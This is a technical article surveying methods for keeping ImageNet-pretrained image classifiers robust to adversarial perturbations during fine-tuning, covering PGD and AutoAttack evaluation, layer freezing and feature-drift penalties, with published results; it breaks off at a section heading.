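# Methods for preserving adversarial robustness when fine-tuning robust backbones

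## Robust backbones, fine-tuning and how robustness is measured

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network trained on one task and training it further on another. In computer vision, the first task is usually classifying images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The second, called the downstream task, is smaller, such as telling apart 200 species of bird. Fine-tuning saves data and computing time because it reuses the features (internal measurements of texture, shape and so on) that the network already computes from an image.

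Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier's predictions stay correct when an image is altered by small changes chosen to cause a mistake. Developers can train a network to be robust before fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computation, but ordinary fine-tuning can then remove much of that robustness. Methods for preserving robustness are meant to train the network on the new task without this loss.

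### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows a typical case, in which an ImageNet classifier labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after the image is changed too faintly to see.

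Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly assigns an image *x* to class *c*, another image *z* is an adversarial example when the classifier's highest score for *z* goes to a class other than *c*, *z* lies within a distance ε of *x*, and *z* is itself a valid image. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Without it, a correctly classified image of a different object would also count as an adversarial example.

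Most work on preserving robustness measures the size of a perturbation by the largest change to any colour value in the image, written ℓ∞. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8. Other papers limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (ℓ2), and those budgets don't convert simply to 255ths.

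### How attacks measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack and perturbation budget. The definition includes the attack because nobody can check every permitted perturbation of an image, so testers have to search for a harmful one.

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker holds the network's weights θ fixed and changes the image so as to raise the loss *L*, the number that training would normally push down:

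$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y))\big)$$

At each step the attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves each value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the budget around the original image (the operator Π). PGD-k means *k* such steps. For example, *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) trains with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. Four steps in one direction are enough to reach the edge of the budget, so the attack has steps left to change direction.

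PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true value. Croce and Hein attribute the misses to the fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the usual loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant changes none of its decisions, but in their experiment it made PGD work again. They built Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far, and paired it with a loss that such rescaling does not affect. Across a set of robustly trained models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of PGD on cross-entropy and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the new loss.

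AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the classifier, up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts towards a network's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published classifiers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. A PGD-10 figure therefore generally overstates robustness relative to an AutoAttack figure for the same perturbation budget, so the two are not interchangeable.

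Measured robustness also depends on smaller choices in the evaluation. Hua and colleagues run AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32×32 images in 10 and 100 classes, but at 4/255 on larger photographs. They also enlarge the CIFAR images inside the model, so the attacker can change only the original pixels. An attacker who could change the enlarged 224×224 images would have 49 times as many values to work with.

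Measuring accuracy at a single perturbation budget also doesn't show how the model performs at smaller budgets. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, and calls this expected robustness. Most papers still report accuracy only at zero and at the target.

### Adversarial training

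The main defence that has held up is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set this out as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image from the training distribution *D*, *y* its correct label and δ the perturbation. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights as if the perturbed images were the real data. Because the update changes the weights, the attacks must be computed afresh at the next step.

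PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The perturbations it found were far apart but had similar losses, which suggests that one with a much higher loss is hard to find by following gradients, although one could still exist.

Robustness of this kind comes with lower clean accuracy. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah et al., 2019) compares two networks on CIFAR-10. The normally trained one reached 95.01% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD-20 at 8/255, while the adversarially trained one reached 87.25% and 45.84%. TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, makes this trade-off adjustable. Its loss has one term for accuracy on the clean image and another, with an adjustable weight, that penalizes any gap between the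 predictions on the clean and perturbed images (*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, 2025).

### Robust backbones

A classifier has a backbone *g*, which turns an image into a list of features, and a head, the final layer, which turns those features into one score per class. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) writes this as *f*(*x*) = *W g*(*x*), where the matrix *W* is the head. A new task has new classes, so it needs a new head, but it can keep the backbone.

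A robust backbone has already been adversarially trained, usually on ImageNet. This helps on a new task because the head only takes weighted sums of features. If a small change to the pixels barely moves the features, it also barely moves the scores, unless the head's weights *W* are large. If the change moves the features of a pig image to where those of airliner images lie, no linear head can tell the two apart.

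Ngnawé and colleagues note that nearly all widely used models in public repositories are non-robust, partly because robust pretraining takes a lot of compute. Experiments on preserving robustness therefore use a small set of backbones. Salman and colleagues released a family of ResNet-50s (a 50-layer convolutional network), which they trained on ImageNet with three attack steps at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Clean ImageNet accuracy falls as the budget grows, from 75.80% for the standard network to 72.05% at 1/255, 63.86% at 4/255 and 54.53% at 8/255. Despite this drop, Salman and colleagues found that robust backbones matched or beat standard ones in clean accuracy on downstream tasks.

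Hua and colleagues use two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, which relate patches of an image to one another instead of sliding filters across it. The robust versions come from a public benchmark, ARES 2.0, and were adversarially trained on ImageNet with PGD-3 at 4/255. Shafahi and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 at 5/255, using a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. Their model reached 59.05% clean accuracy on ImageNet and roughly 27% under PGD-20. Even a good robust backbone therefore misclassifies most images when attacked at its own training budget, which limits how much robustness a downstream task can gain from it.

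ResNets also contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale the features between other layers. During training, each of these layers uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images. It also keeps running statistics, a record of these values over the training set, for use at test time (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *TWINS*). Each layer also has affine parameters, a scale and a shift for each channel, which the optimiser updates like any other weights.

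### Clean and adversarial fine-tuning

Someone who wants a robust classifier for a new task, and can obtain a robust backbone, has three main options.

Clean fine-tuning adapts a robust backbone to a downstream task by training only on unmodified images from that task. Linear probing, the most cautious form, freezes the backbone and trains only a new head, while full fine-tuning can change every weight. Neither uses adversarial examples during training, so any robustness in the finished classifier must come from the backbone.

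Adversarial fine-tuning starts from the same backbone but solves the min-max problem on the downstream images. It can also update all the weights or only some of them. Hua and colleagues split the weights into a frozen set and a tunable set. They compute the attack through the whole network, but the minimisation step updates only the tunable set. The robust backbone is a better starting point, and the downstream training adds further robustness.

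Adversarial training from scratch starts from random weights instead of a pretrained backbone. It suits large downstream datasets. Shafahi and colleagues point out that robustness suffers on small datasets, and that the large networks robustness tends to require may badly overfit.

Those who have only a standard backbone can still fine-tune it adversarially, but it is a poor starting point. Ngnawé and colleagues found that with a standard ViT or Swin and a perturbation budget of 4/255, clean accuracy fell at least 10% short of ordinary fine-tuning on each of five datasets. At 8/255, clean accuracy ended below 5% for both networks on a dataset of aircraft photographs.

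Inherited robustness is the robust accuracy that a classifier shows after clean fine-tuning of a robust backbone, and acquired robustness is what adversarial fine-tuning adds. To separate them, Hua and colleagues fine-tune the same backbone twice, once on clean and once on adversarial images, and attack both resulting models. The robust accuracy of the cleanly fine-tuned model measures inherited robustness, and the gap between the two models measures acquired robustness. This split is useful but inexact, because the two runs end with different weights. Adversarial fine-tuning may also preserve some of the backbone's robustness that clean fine-tuning would have destroyed, and the gap would then include this as acquired robustness.

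Hua and colleagues conjecture that their backbones pass on little protection against attacks of 8/255 because they were pretrained only against attacks of 4/255. A method that relies on inherited robustness may therefore look strong when tested at 4/255 and weak at 8/255, while adversarial fine-tuning can train the model directly against the larger attacks.

### Counting the cost

Training times depend on hardware, so a more portable measure of compute is the number of combined forward and backward passes per image. In each pass, the network computes its scores and then the gradient of the loss. A clean training step takes one pass. Each step of a PGD attack also takes one, to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the weight update after the attack takes one more. A PGD-*k* training step therefore takes about *k* + 1 passes, or 4 for PGD-3, 8 for PGD-7 and 11 for PGD-10. Published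 estimates often leave out the last pass. For example, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* estimates that robust fine-tuning with ten attack steps takes ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 20 epochs (complete runs through the data) takes a million passes with clean training and eight million with PGD-7. Pretraining the robust backbone with Salman and colleagues' recipe of 90 epochs and three attack steps takes about 360 passes for every ImageNet image, compared with 90 for standard training, but one group can do this once and everyone else can download the result.

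The unit is least accurate for linear probing. Clean linear probing needs no gradients in the backbone, and if it doesn't randomly crop or flip the images, it can compute their features once and store them. Adversarial linear probing can't avoid this computation, because the attack has to backpropagate through the whole frozen backbone to reach the pixels.

### Why clean fine-tuning loses robustness

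These drawbacks make clean fine-tuning attractive, if the robustness survives it. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still described keeping pretrained models robust through fine-tuning as an open challenge. The difficulty is that clean fine-tuning computes its loss only on unmodified images. Two sets of features that classify those images equally well have the same loss, even if only one set is stable under a perturbation of 4/255. Gradient descent will therefore replace stable features with fragile ones wherever the fragile ones fit the new images slightly better, and it can destroy more robustness when it can change more layers.

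## Freezing layers and choosing how many to retrain

The developer can freeze the early layers of the robust backbone and train only the later ones on the new task, so that clean fine-tuning can't replace the stable features in the frozen layers. The main decision is how many layers to retrain, because the classifier fits the new task poorly with too few and loses its robustness with too many.

### How freezing works

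Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, describe the usual procedure for a network of *L* layers. The developer copies the robust network, replaces its head with a new one that has an output for each downstream class, and picks a number *k*. The first *L* − *k* layers stay fixed, and the last *k*, including the head, train on clean downstream images:

$$\min_{\theta_{L-k+1},\dots,\theta_L}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f^{(L-k+1..L)}(f^{(1..L-k)}(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

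The inner function is frozen and turns the image into features, and the outer function is trained on those features. Each image still passes through the whole network, but the optimiser changes only the weights of the last *k* layers. Setting *k* = 1 gives linear probing, and *k* = *L* gives full fine-tuning.

### Why a frozen backbone limits the attacker

In linear probing, the backbone *g* computes exactly the same function after training as before. For any given image, there is a largest distance that an attacker with budget ε can move the features, and no choice of head can increase it. Nern and colleagues use this to prove when an attack must fail. Each row *W*<sub>*j*</sub> of the head's weights produces the score (logit) for one class *j*. If the classifier assigns *x* to class *y*, let *m*<sub>*j*</sub> be the gap between the scores of *y* and *j*, and *d*<sub>*j*</sub> the length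 of *W*<sub>*y*</sub> − *W*<sub>*j*</sub>. No permitted perturbation δ can change the decision as long as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{m_j}{d_j}$$

An attack changes the gap between the scores of *y* and *j* by the dot product of *W*<sub>*y*</sub> − *W*<sub>*j*</sub> with the shift in the features. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. If this bound is smaller than the original gap for every rival class *j*, then *y* keeps the highest score.

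Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 3 points above "dog", and the difference between the two rows of weights has length 2. The threshold is 3/2 = 1.5. A feature shift of length 1.4 can close the gap by at most 2.8 points, so "cat" still scores at least 0.2 higher. A shift of 1.6 could close it by 3.2 and flip the decision, but only if it points within about 20 degrees of the worst direction. Doubling all the head's weights would make the classifier more confident but no more robust, because the score gap and the length of the weight difference would both double, leaving the threshold at 1.5.

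The condition assumes a linear head but nothing about how the backbone was pretrained. It is sufficient but not necessary, and it is strict in practice. Nern and colleagues trained a linear head for CIFAR-10 on a robust CIFAR-100 backbone and attacked it at 8/255. Of the test images, the classifier got 42.2% right under attack, but only 13.4% met the condition. Every image that met it withstood the attack, but this is not a guarantee because Nern and colleagues had to search for the largest feature shift with PGD, which can miss it.

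They also prove a bound on the average loss. With probability at least 1 − ρ over *n* independently drawn images,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}-\mathcal{L} \;\le\; C_1\,L(W)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the loss that the attack adds. *C*<sub>1</sub> limits how fast the loss can change with the scores and equals 2 for cross-entropy. *L*(*W*) measures the size of the head's weights, which for cross-entropy is the length of the longest row. The average that follows is the backbone's adversarial sensitivity, the typical distance an attacker can move its features. The last term covers sampling error and is valid only if the loss never exceeds some maximum *C*<sub>2</sub>.

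This bound is also loose. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack raised the average loss by 0.74, while the bound, without the sampling term, allows an increase of about 8.6 (2 × 4.4 × 0.98). Still, the bound suggests keeping the head's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, the norm of the weight matrix's longest row fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the added loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. Some of that improvement may only reflect scale, since smaller scores reduce differences in loss without moving any decision boundary.

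A more direct approach is to widen the score gap relative to the weights, which raises the threshold itself. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) did this for speech recordings in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*. They made the backbones robust, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on clean recordings. They then trained the classifier further to increase the distance between each recording's features and the nearest decision boundary. Across 12 pairings of backbone and task, this last step raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points, without any adversarial examples from the downstream task.

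### Retraining only the head

Shafahi and colleagues first tested which layers a robust network's robustness depends on. They divided robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers into 17 blocks each, then reset the last block to random weights and retrained it on clean images from the same dataset. They repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three and so on. Under PGD-20 at 8/255, retraining only the final layers slightly increased robustness, but robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. Most of the robustness therefore came from the features, and a head trained on clean images could use it.

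The next experiment transferred frozen CIFAR-100 backbones to CIFAR-10. With a robust backbone, a new CIFAR-10 head reached 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% accuracy under PGD-20. With a standard backbone, the figures were 83.05% and 0.00%. All the robustness therefore came from the robust backbone, but clean accuracy was 11 points lower. Adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10 gave higher clean and robust accuracy than either transferred backbone.

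The similarity of the two tasks also mattered. Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two random halves of 50 classes, trained a robust network on one half, and then trained a new head for each half on the network's frozen features. The head for the original half reached 64.96% clean and 25.16% robust accuracy, and the head for the unfamiliar half reached 58.48% and 15.86%. They averaged the two results and concluded that freezing had matched adversarial training on all of CIFAR-100, which gave 59.87% and 22.76%. That comparison favours freezing, because each head chose among 50 classes instead of 100.

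A backbone trained on ImageNet gave much higher clean accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images to ImageNet size and retrained only the head of their robust ResNet-50, using clean images. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 88.33% clean accuracy and 22.66% under PGD-20 at 5/255. The same architecture adversarially trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 82.00% and 53.11%, so freezing the backbone raised clean accuracy by about 6 points and lowered robust accuracy by about 30. On CIFAR-100, the model with the frozen backbone reached 68.88% clean and 15.21% robust accuracy, compared with 59.90% and 29.54% from scratch.

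The robust ImageNet backbone also had lower clean accuracy than a standard one, by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100. Salman and colleagues saw no such drop across their 12 classification tasks, and *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports higher clean accuracy from robust backbones on six datasets when the last three blocks are retrained. The perturbation budget used in pretraining may explain part of the disagreement. Shafahi and colleagues tested one ImageNet backbone, trained at 5/255, while Salman and colleagues could choose from several, including some trained at much smaller budgets.

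### Small datasets and training time

Freezing works best when the downstream dataset is small. Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 training images per class and compared three approaches: adversarial training from scratch, adversarial fine-tuning of the robust ImageNet backbone with PGD-3, and training a head on the frozen backbone with clean images. With very few images per class, the frozen backbone gave the best clean and robust accuracy. As the number of images grew, adversarial fine-tuning overtook it on robust accuracy but not on clean accuracy. The pattern was similar on subsets of CIFAR-10.

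A likely reason is that robust features are hard to learn from a few examples. The frozen backbone has already learned its features from ImageNet, and the new head for CIFAR-100 has only about 205,000 weights to fit. Adversarial fine-tuning becomes worthwhile once there are enough downstream images for the network to learn robustness that generalizes to new images.

Freezing also requires the least compute. Shafahi and colleagues report about a threefold saving over fine-tuning with PGD-3, and stronger attacks widen the difference. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) trained a robust Swin transformer for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, on one Nvidia A100 GPU. Clean linear probing took 0.71 hours and clean full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours, while adversarial full fine-tuning with PGD-7 took 13.50 hours. Freezing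 saves little time when training includes attacks, since adversarial linear probing still took 11.98 hours.

### How many layers to retrain

Retraining only the head may not be enough for a new task. Chen and colleagues repeated the block-by-block experiment but retrained the blocks on a new dataset, moving one robust network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and another from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Both networks had originally trained against PGD-7 at 8/255, and the test attack was PGD-100 at the same budget.

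Retraining only the head gave low clean and robust accuracy. Retraining the last few blocks raised both. As more blocks were retrained, clean accuracy kept rising, but robust accuracy quickly fell to almost zero.

Shafahi and colleagues had seen a nearly flat line followed by a drop. The initial rise was missing because they retrained the layers on the same classes as before, so the frozen features already suited the task and there was little to gain from changing them. On a new task, a classifier that uses features learned for the old classes misclassifies many images even without an attack, and those images can't count towards robust accuracy. Retraining a few blocks corrects some of these errors, and some of the corrected images also withstand the attack.

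Robust accuracy is the product of clean accuracy and the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, retraining four blocks gave 83.22% clean and 25.23% robust accuracy, so that share was about 30%. Retraining six blocks lowered the share to 29% but raised clean accuracy to 86.92%, so robust accuracy barely changed, at 25.38%. With eight blocks the share fell to 20%, and the further gain in clean accuracy was too small to offset the drop.

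The survival rate falls because retrained layers can amplify small differences in the features they receive. The frozen layers still limit how far an attack can move those features, but they don't limit the amplification that follows. Suppose an attack moves the features by 0.1, and each retrained layer can double a difference. The shift can then reach 0.8 after three retrained layers and 1.6 after four, which exceeds the threshold of 1.5 in the earlier example. Clean training does not explicitly penalize this growth, so some methods constrain the retrained weights directly.

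Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, provide an independent check with a 56-layer ResNet. The table compares their results with those of the other groups. Every group trained its backbone adversarially on CIFAR-100, retrained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and tested with a PGD attack at about 8/255. The networks and the number of attack steps differ, so comparisons are safest between rows from the same group.

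| Experiment | Retrained part | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Head | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Chen and colleagues | Last 4 blocks | 83.22% | 25.23% |
| Chen and colleagues | Last 6 blocks | 86.92% | 25.38% |
| Chen and colleagues | Last 8 blocks | 90.82% | 18.54% |
| Davchev and colleagues | Head | 64.9% | 12.0% |
| Davchev and colleagues | Last 18 layers | 84.6% | 12.5% |
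| Davchev and colleagues | All 56 layers | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Nern and colleagues | Head | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| Nern and colleagues | All layers | 94.2% | 3.9% |

Retraining every layer on clean images destroys nearly all the robustness here. Retraining only some of the layers is more promising. Davchev and colleagues gained almost 20 points of clean accuracy by retraining 18 layers instead of one, with no loss of robust accuracy. The backbone seems to matter at least as much as the number of layers retrained. With only a new head, the newer backbone that Nern and colleagues downloaded from a public benchmark kept more than twice as much robustness as the one Shafahi and colleagues trained. Differences between the attacks may account for some of that gap.

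Davchev and colleagues also ran black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see the network and builds the perturbations on a different one. Under black-box PGD, the network with 18 retrained layers scored 81.6%, almost the same as the 82.1% of a network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. Under the ordinary PGD attack, which uses the network's own gradients, the retrained network scored 12.5% and the adversarially trained one 36.1%. A developer who tested only with black-box attacks would have missed most of the lost robustness.

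No single value of *k* works everywhere. When Chen and colleagues retrained the last six blocks in several other transfers, robust accuracy was 30.25% from CIFAR-100 to a set of German traffic signs, 17.64% from CIFAR-100 to SVHN, and 6.08% from the traffic signs to SVHN. They leave the search for the best *k* to future work. A developer can train versions with several values of *k* and attack each one on held-out images. This takes much less compute than adversarial fine-tuning because the attack runs only during evaluation, not at every training step.

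### When the frozen features don't suit the new images

A frozen backbone keeps its function, but that function may be stable only on images similar to its training images. Nern and colleagues measured the adversarial sensitivity of a robust ImageNet backbone on several datasets, with an attack budget of 1/255. The sensitivity was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image (photographs of landscapes and buildings), 15.7 on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32×32 to 256×256, and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing, enlarged in the same way).

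The robustness of linear probing varied with the sensitivity score. Robust accuracy was 85.3% on Intel Image, 15.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST, although clean accuracy was at least 87% on all three. The score needs no labels or new head, so a developer can compute it before fine-tuning to see whether freezing is likely to work.

With this backbone, clean full fine-tuning did better than linear probing, although it had ruined the CIFAR-100 backbone. Robust accuracy was 38.4% on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST, and sensitivity on Fashion-MNIST fell from 53.2 to 9.0. When the frozen features are already fragile on the new images, there is little robustness to protect, and adapting the backbone can make the features more stable. These results are for a very small attack budget and don't show that a model fine-tuned on clean images would withstand an attack of 4/255 or 8/255.

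Enlarging the images less can also help. When Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to only 128×128, linear probing reached 57% robust accuracy instead of 16%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. At 64×64, both were lower, with 48% robust accuracy and 64% clean accuracy.

Results on the pretraining task are still useful for choosing between backbones. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares ResNet backbones pretrained with and without labels, and finds that those most vulnerable on ImageNet also tend to be the most vulnerable after linear probing on other datasets. But such a ranking doesn't show how much robustness the chosen backbone will keep on a particular dataset.

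Testing only the features can also be misleading. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) examines backbones made robust to attacks that shift the features as far as possible. The backbones resisted those attacks, but PGD run through the new head still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A smaller feature shift can still change the predicted class if it crosses the decision boundary, so the final test has to attack the whole classifier.

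### Deeper heads on frozen features

A developer can add layers to the head instead of unfreezing layers in the backbone. Shafahi and colleagues tried this because their linear CIFAR-100 head on the frozen ImageNet backbone reached only 88.84% accuracy on its training images, which suggested that the head was too simple for the task. They added hidden layers of 2,048 units each between the frozen features and the class scores.

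A single hidden layer in the head brought training accuracy to 100%, but accuracy on new images didn't improve, and more layers could lower it slightly. The larger heads were overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and batch normalization recovered a little of the lost accuracy.

Robust accuracy under PGD-20, by contrast, appeared to rise with every added layer. But it also rose with a standard backbone, which has no robustness to pass on, from 0.00% with a linear head to 0.31% with three hidden layers and 6.61% with five. Shafahi and colleagues therefore suspected that the deeper heads were so confident that the cross-entropy gradient had vanished.

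To check, they switched to the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the class scores without first turning them into probabilities, so it doesn't flatten out when the classifier is very confident. With this loss, a 20-step attack reduced the standard backbone's robust accuracy to 0.00%, which showed that the apparent gain had been a failure of the attack. The classifiers on the robust backbone kept their robustness at every depth tested, so deeper heads neither harmed nor clearly improved robustness in this experiment. The linear-head condition of Nern and colleagues doesn't cover deeper heads, because they can amplify a feature shift just as retrained backbone layers can.

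False gains of this kind still occur. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) re-examines a classifier head trained on frozen features from an image-generating diffusion model. The original evaluation had reported 46.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack that averages over the classifier's random behaviour reduced this to 17.3%. A simple way to catch such errors is to run the same attack on a standard backbone with an identical head, as Shafahi and colleagues did. If the standard backbone also appears robust, the attack is probably too weak.

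## Penalising drift from the robust features

With a feature penalty, the developer fine-tunes every layer on clean images but adds a loss term that grows as the features move away from those of the original robust backbone. This constrains the backbone less than freezing does. Freezing keeps the backbone robust by preventing any change to it, including changes that the new task needs.

### From matching outputs to matching features

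The idea comes from continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn and tends to get worse at the earlier ones. Li and Hoiem's learning without forgetting (LwF) counters this with distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). LwF uses a copy of the network from before the new training as the teacher, and trains the student to keep its logits close to the teacher's.

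Shafahi and colleagues used the same idea to preserve robustness, but changed what the student has to match. Because a robust network's robustness comes mainly from its features, they penalised changes in the output of the penultimate layer, which feeds the head, instead of changes in the logits:

$$\min_{W,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(W g_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|g_\theta(x)-g_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2\Big]$$

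Here *g* with weights θ<sub>0</sub> is the original robust backbone, *g* with weights θ is the backbone during fine-tuning, and *W* is the new head. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the Euclidean distance between the old and new features, multiplied by a penalty weight λ. Setting λ = 0 gives clean full fine-tuning, while a very large λ makes the features stay almost fixed, so the result approaches linear probing.

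The loss contains no adversarial examples, so it isn't obvious why it should preserve robustness. The triangle inequality shows what the penalty controls. For any perturbation δ,

$$\|g_\theta(x+\delta)-g_\theta(x)\| \le \|g_\theta(x+\delta)-g_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)\| + \|g_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)-g_{\theta_0}(x)\| + \|g_{\theta_0}(x)-g_\theta(x)\|$$

The left side is how far the attack moves the new features. On the right, the middle term is how far the attack moves the old features, which is small for a robust backbone. The last term is the drift on the clean image, which the penalty keeps small. The first term is the drift on the attacked image, and nothing in the loss limits it directly. It starts at zero because fine-tuning starts from the robust weights, but it can grow because two networks can agree on every training image and still differ at nearby points. The penalty therefore makes robustness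 more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee it.

### Training procedure and cost

Shafahi and colleagues trained for 20,000 iterations with batches of 128 images, or about 51 epochs of CIFAR-10. For the first half they updated only the new head. This warm start keeps a randomly initialised head from sending arbitrary gradients into the backbone. For the second half they updated all the weights except the batch-normalisation parameters.

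The original backbone's features for a given image never change, so they were computed once for the whole downstream training set and then loaded from memory. Each training step therefore takes about one pass per image, the same as ordinary clean fine-tuning, compared with eight for PGD-7.

As with linear probing, storing the features rules out data augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the robust network's features for an image and for its augmented version was about 5.5. Shafahi and colleagues judged this too large to ignore, so they trained without augmentation. A developer who wants augmentation can run the old backbone on each augmented image. This adds a forward pass to every step but takes much less compute than running an attack.

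### How strong the penalty should be

The table shows the effect of increasing the penalty weight, with a robust CIFAR-100 backbone and clean CIFAR-10 images. The original results are from Shafahi and colleagues, who attacked with PGD-20. The rerun is from Chen and colleagues, who used a similar network and PGD-100. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Penalty weight λ | Original, clean | Original, robust | Rerun, clean | Rerun, robust |
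|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% | – | – |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% | 89.87% | 0.22% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% | – | – |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% | 84.86% | 8.59% |
| 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% | 81.45% | 16.67% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% | 74.87% | 17.59% |
| Frozen backbone | 72.05% | 17.70% | – | – |

In the original runs, the weakest penalty had almost no effect, and nearly all the robustness disappeared. Raising the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.0025 restored most of it, more than tripling robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy by about 4 points. Increases beyond 0.005 mostly reduced clean accuracy.

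A penalty weight of around 0.005 gave the best compromise between clean and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with the frozen backbone, and robust accuracy was almost the same. The features were slightly less robust, since 22% of correctly classified images withstood the attack, compared with 25% for the frozen backbone, but the higher clean accuracy made up for this. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Shafahi and colleagues used augmentation with the frozen backbone but not with the penalty.

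The best weight depends on the task. On the split CIFAR-100 task, where the backbone had trained on the other half of the classes, a weight of 0.005 gave only 10.52% robust accuracy. At 0.01, clean accuracy was 63.32%, about 5 points higher than with a frozen backbone (58.48%), and robust accuracy was nearly the same (15.68% compared with 15.86%). At 0.1, clean accuracy was 55.14%, lower than with freezing. A strong penalty should give much the same result as freezing, so the missing augmentation probably explains the difference.

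The rerun shows the same trade-off, but at larger penalty weights. At λ = 0.005 it had higher clean accuracy than the original but about half the robust accuracy, and it needed λ = 0.01 to keep most of the robustness. The learning rate is a likely cause. Chen and colleagues started at 0.1, while Shafahi and colleagues give 0.001 in their main text and 0.01 in their appendix. Larger steps can move the features further before the penalty pulls them back. Developers therefore have to tune λ for their own set-up by attacking the model on held-out images, because choosing λ by clean accuracy alone would always lead to the weakest penalty.

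### Recovering clean accuracy on the same dataset

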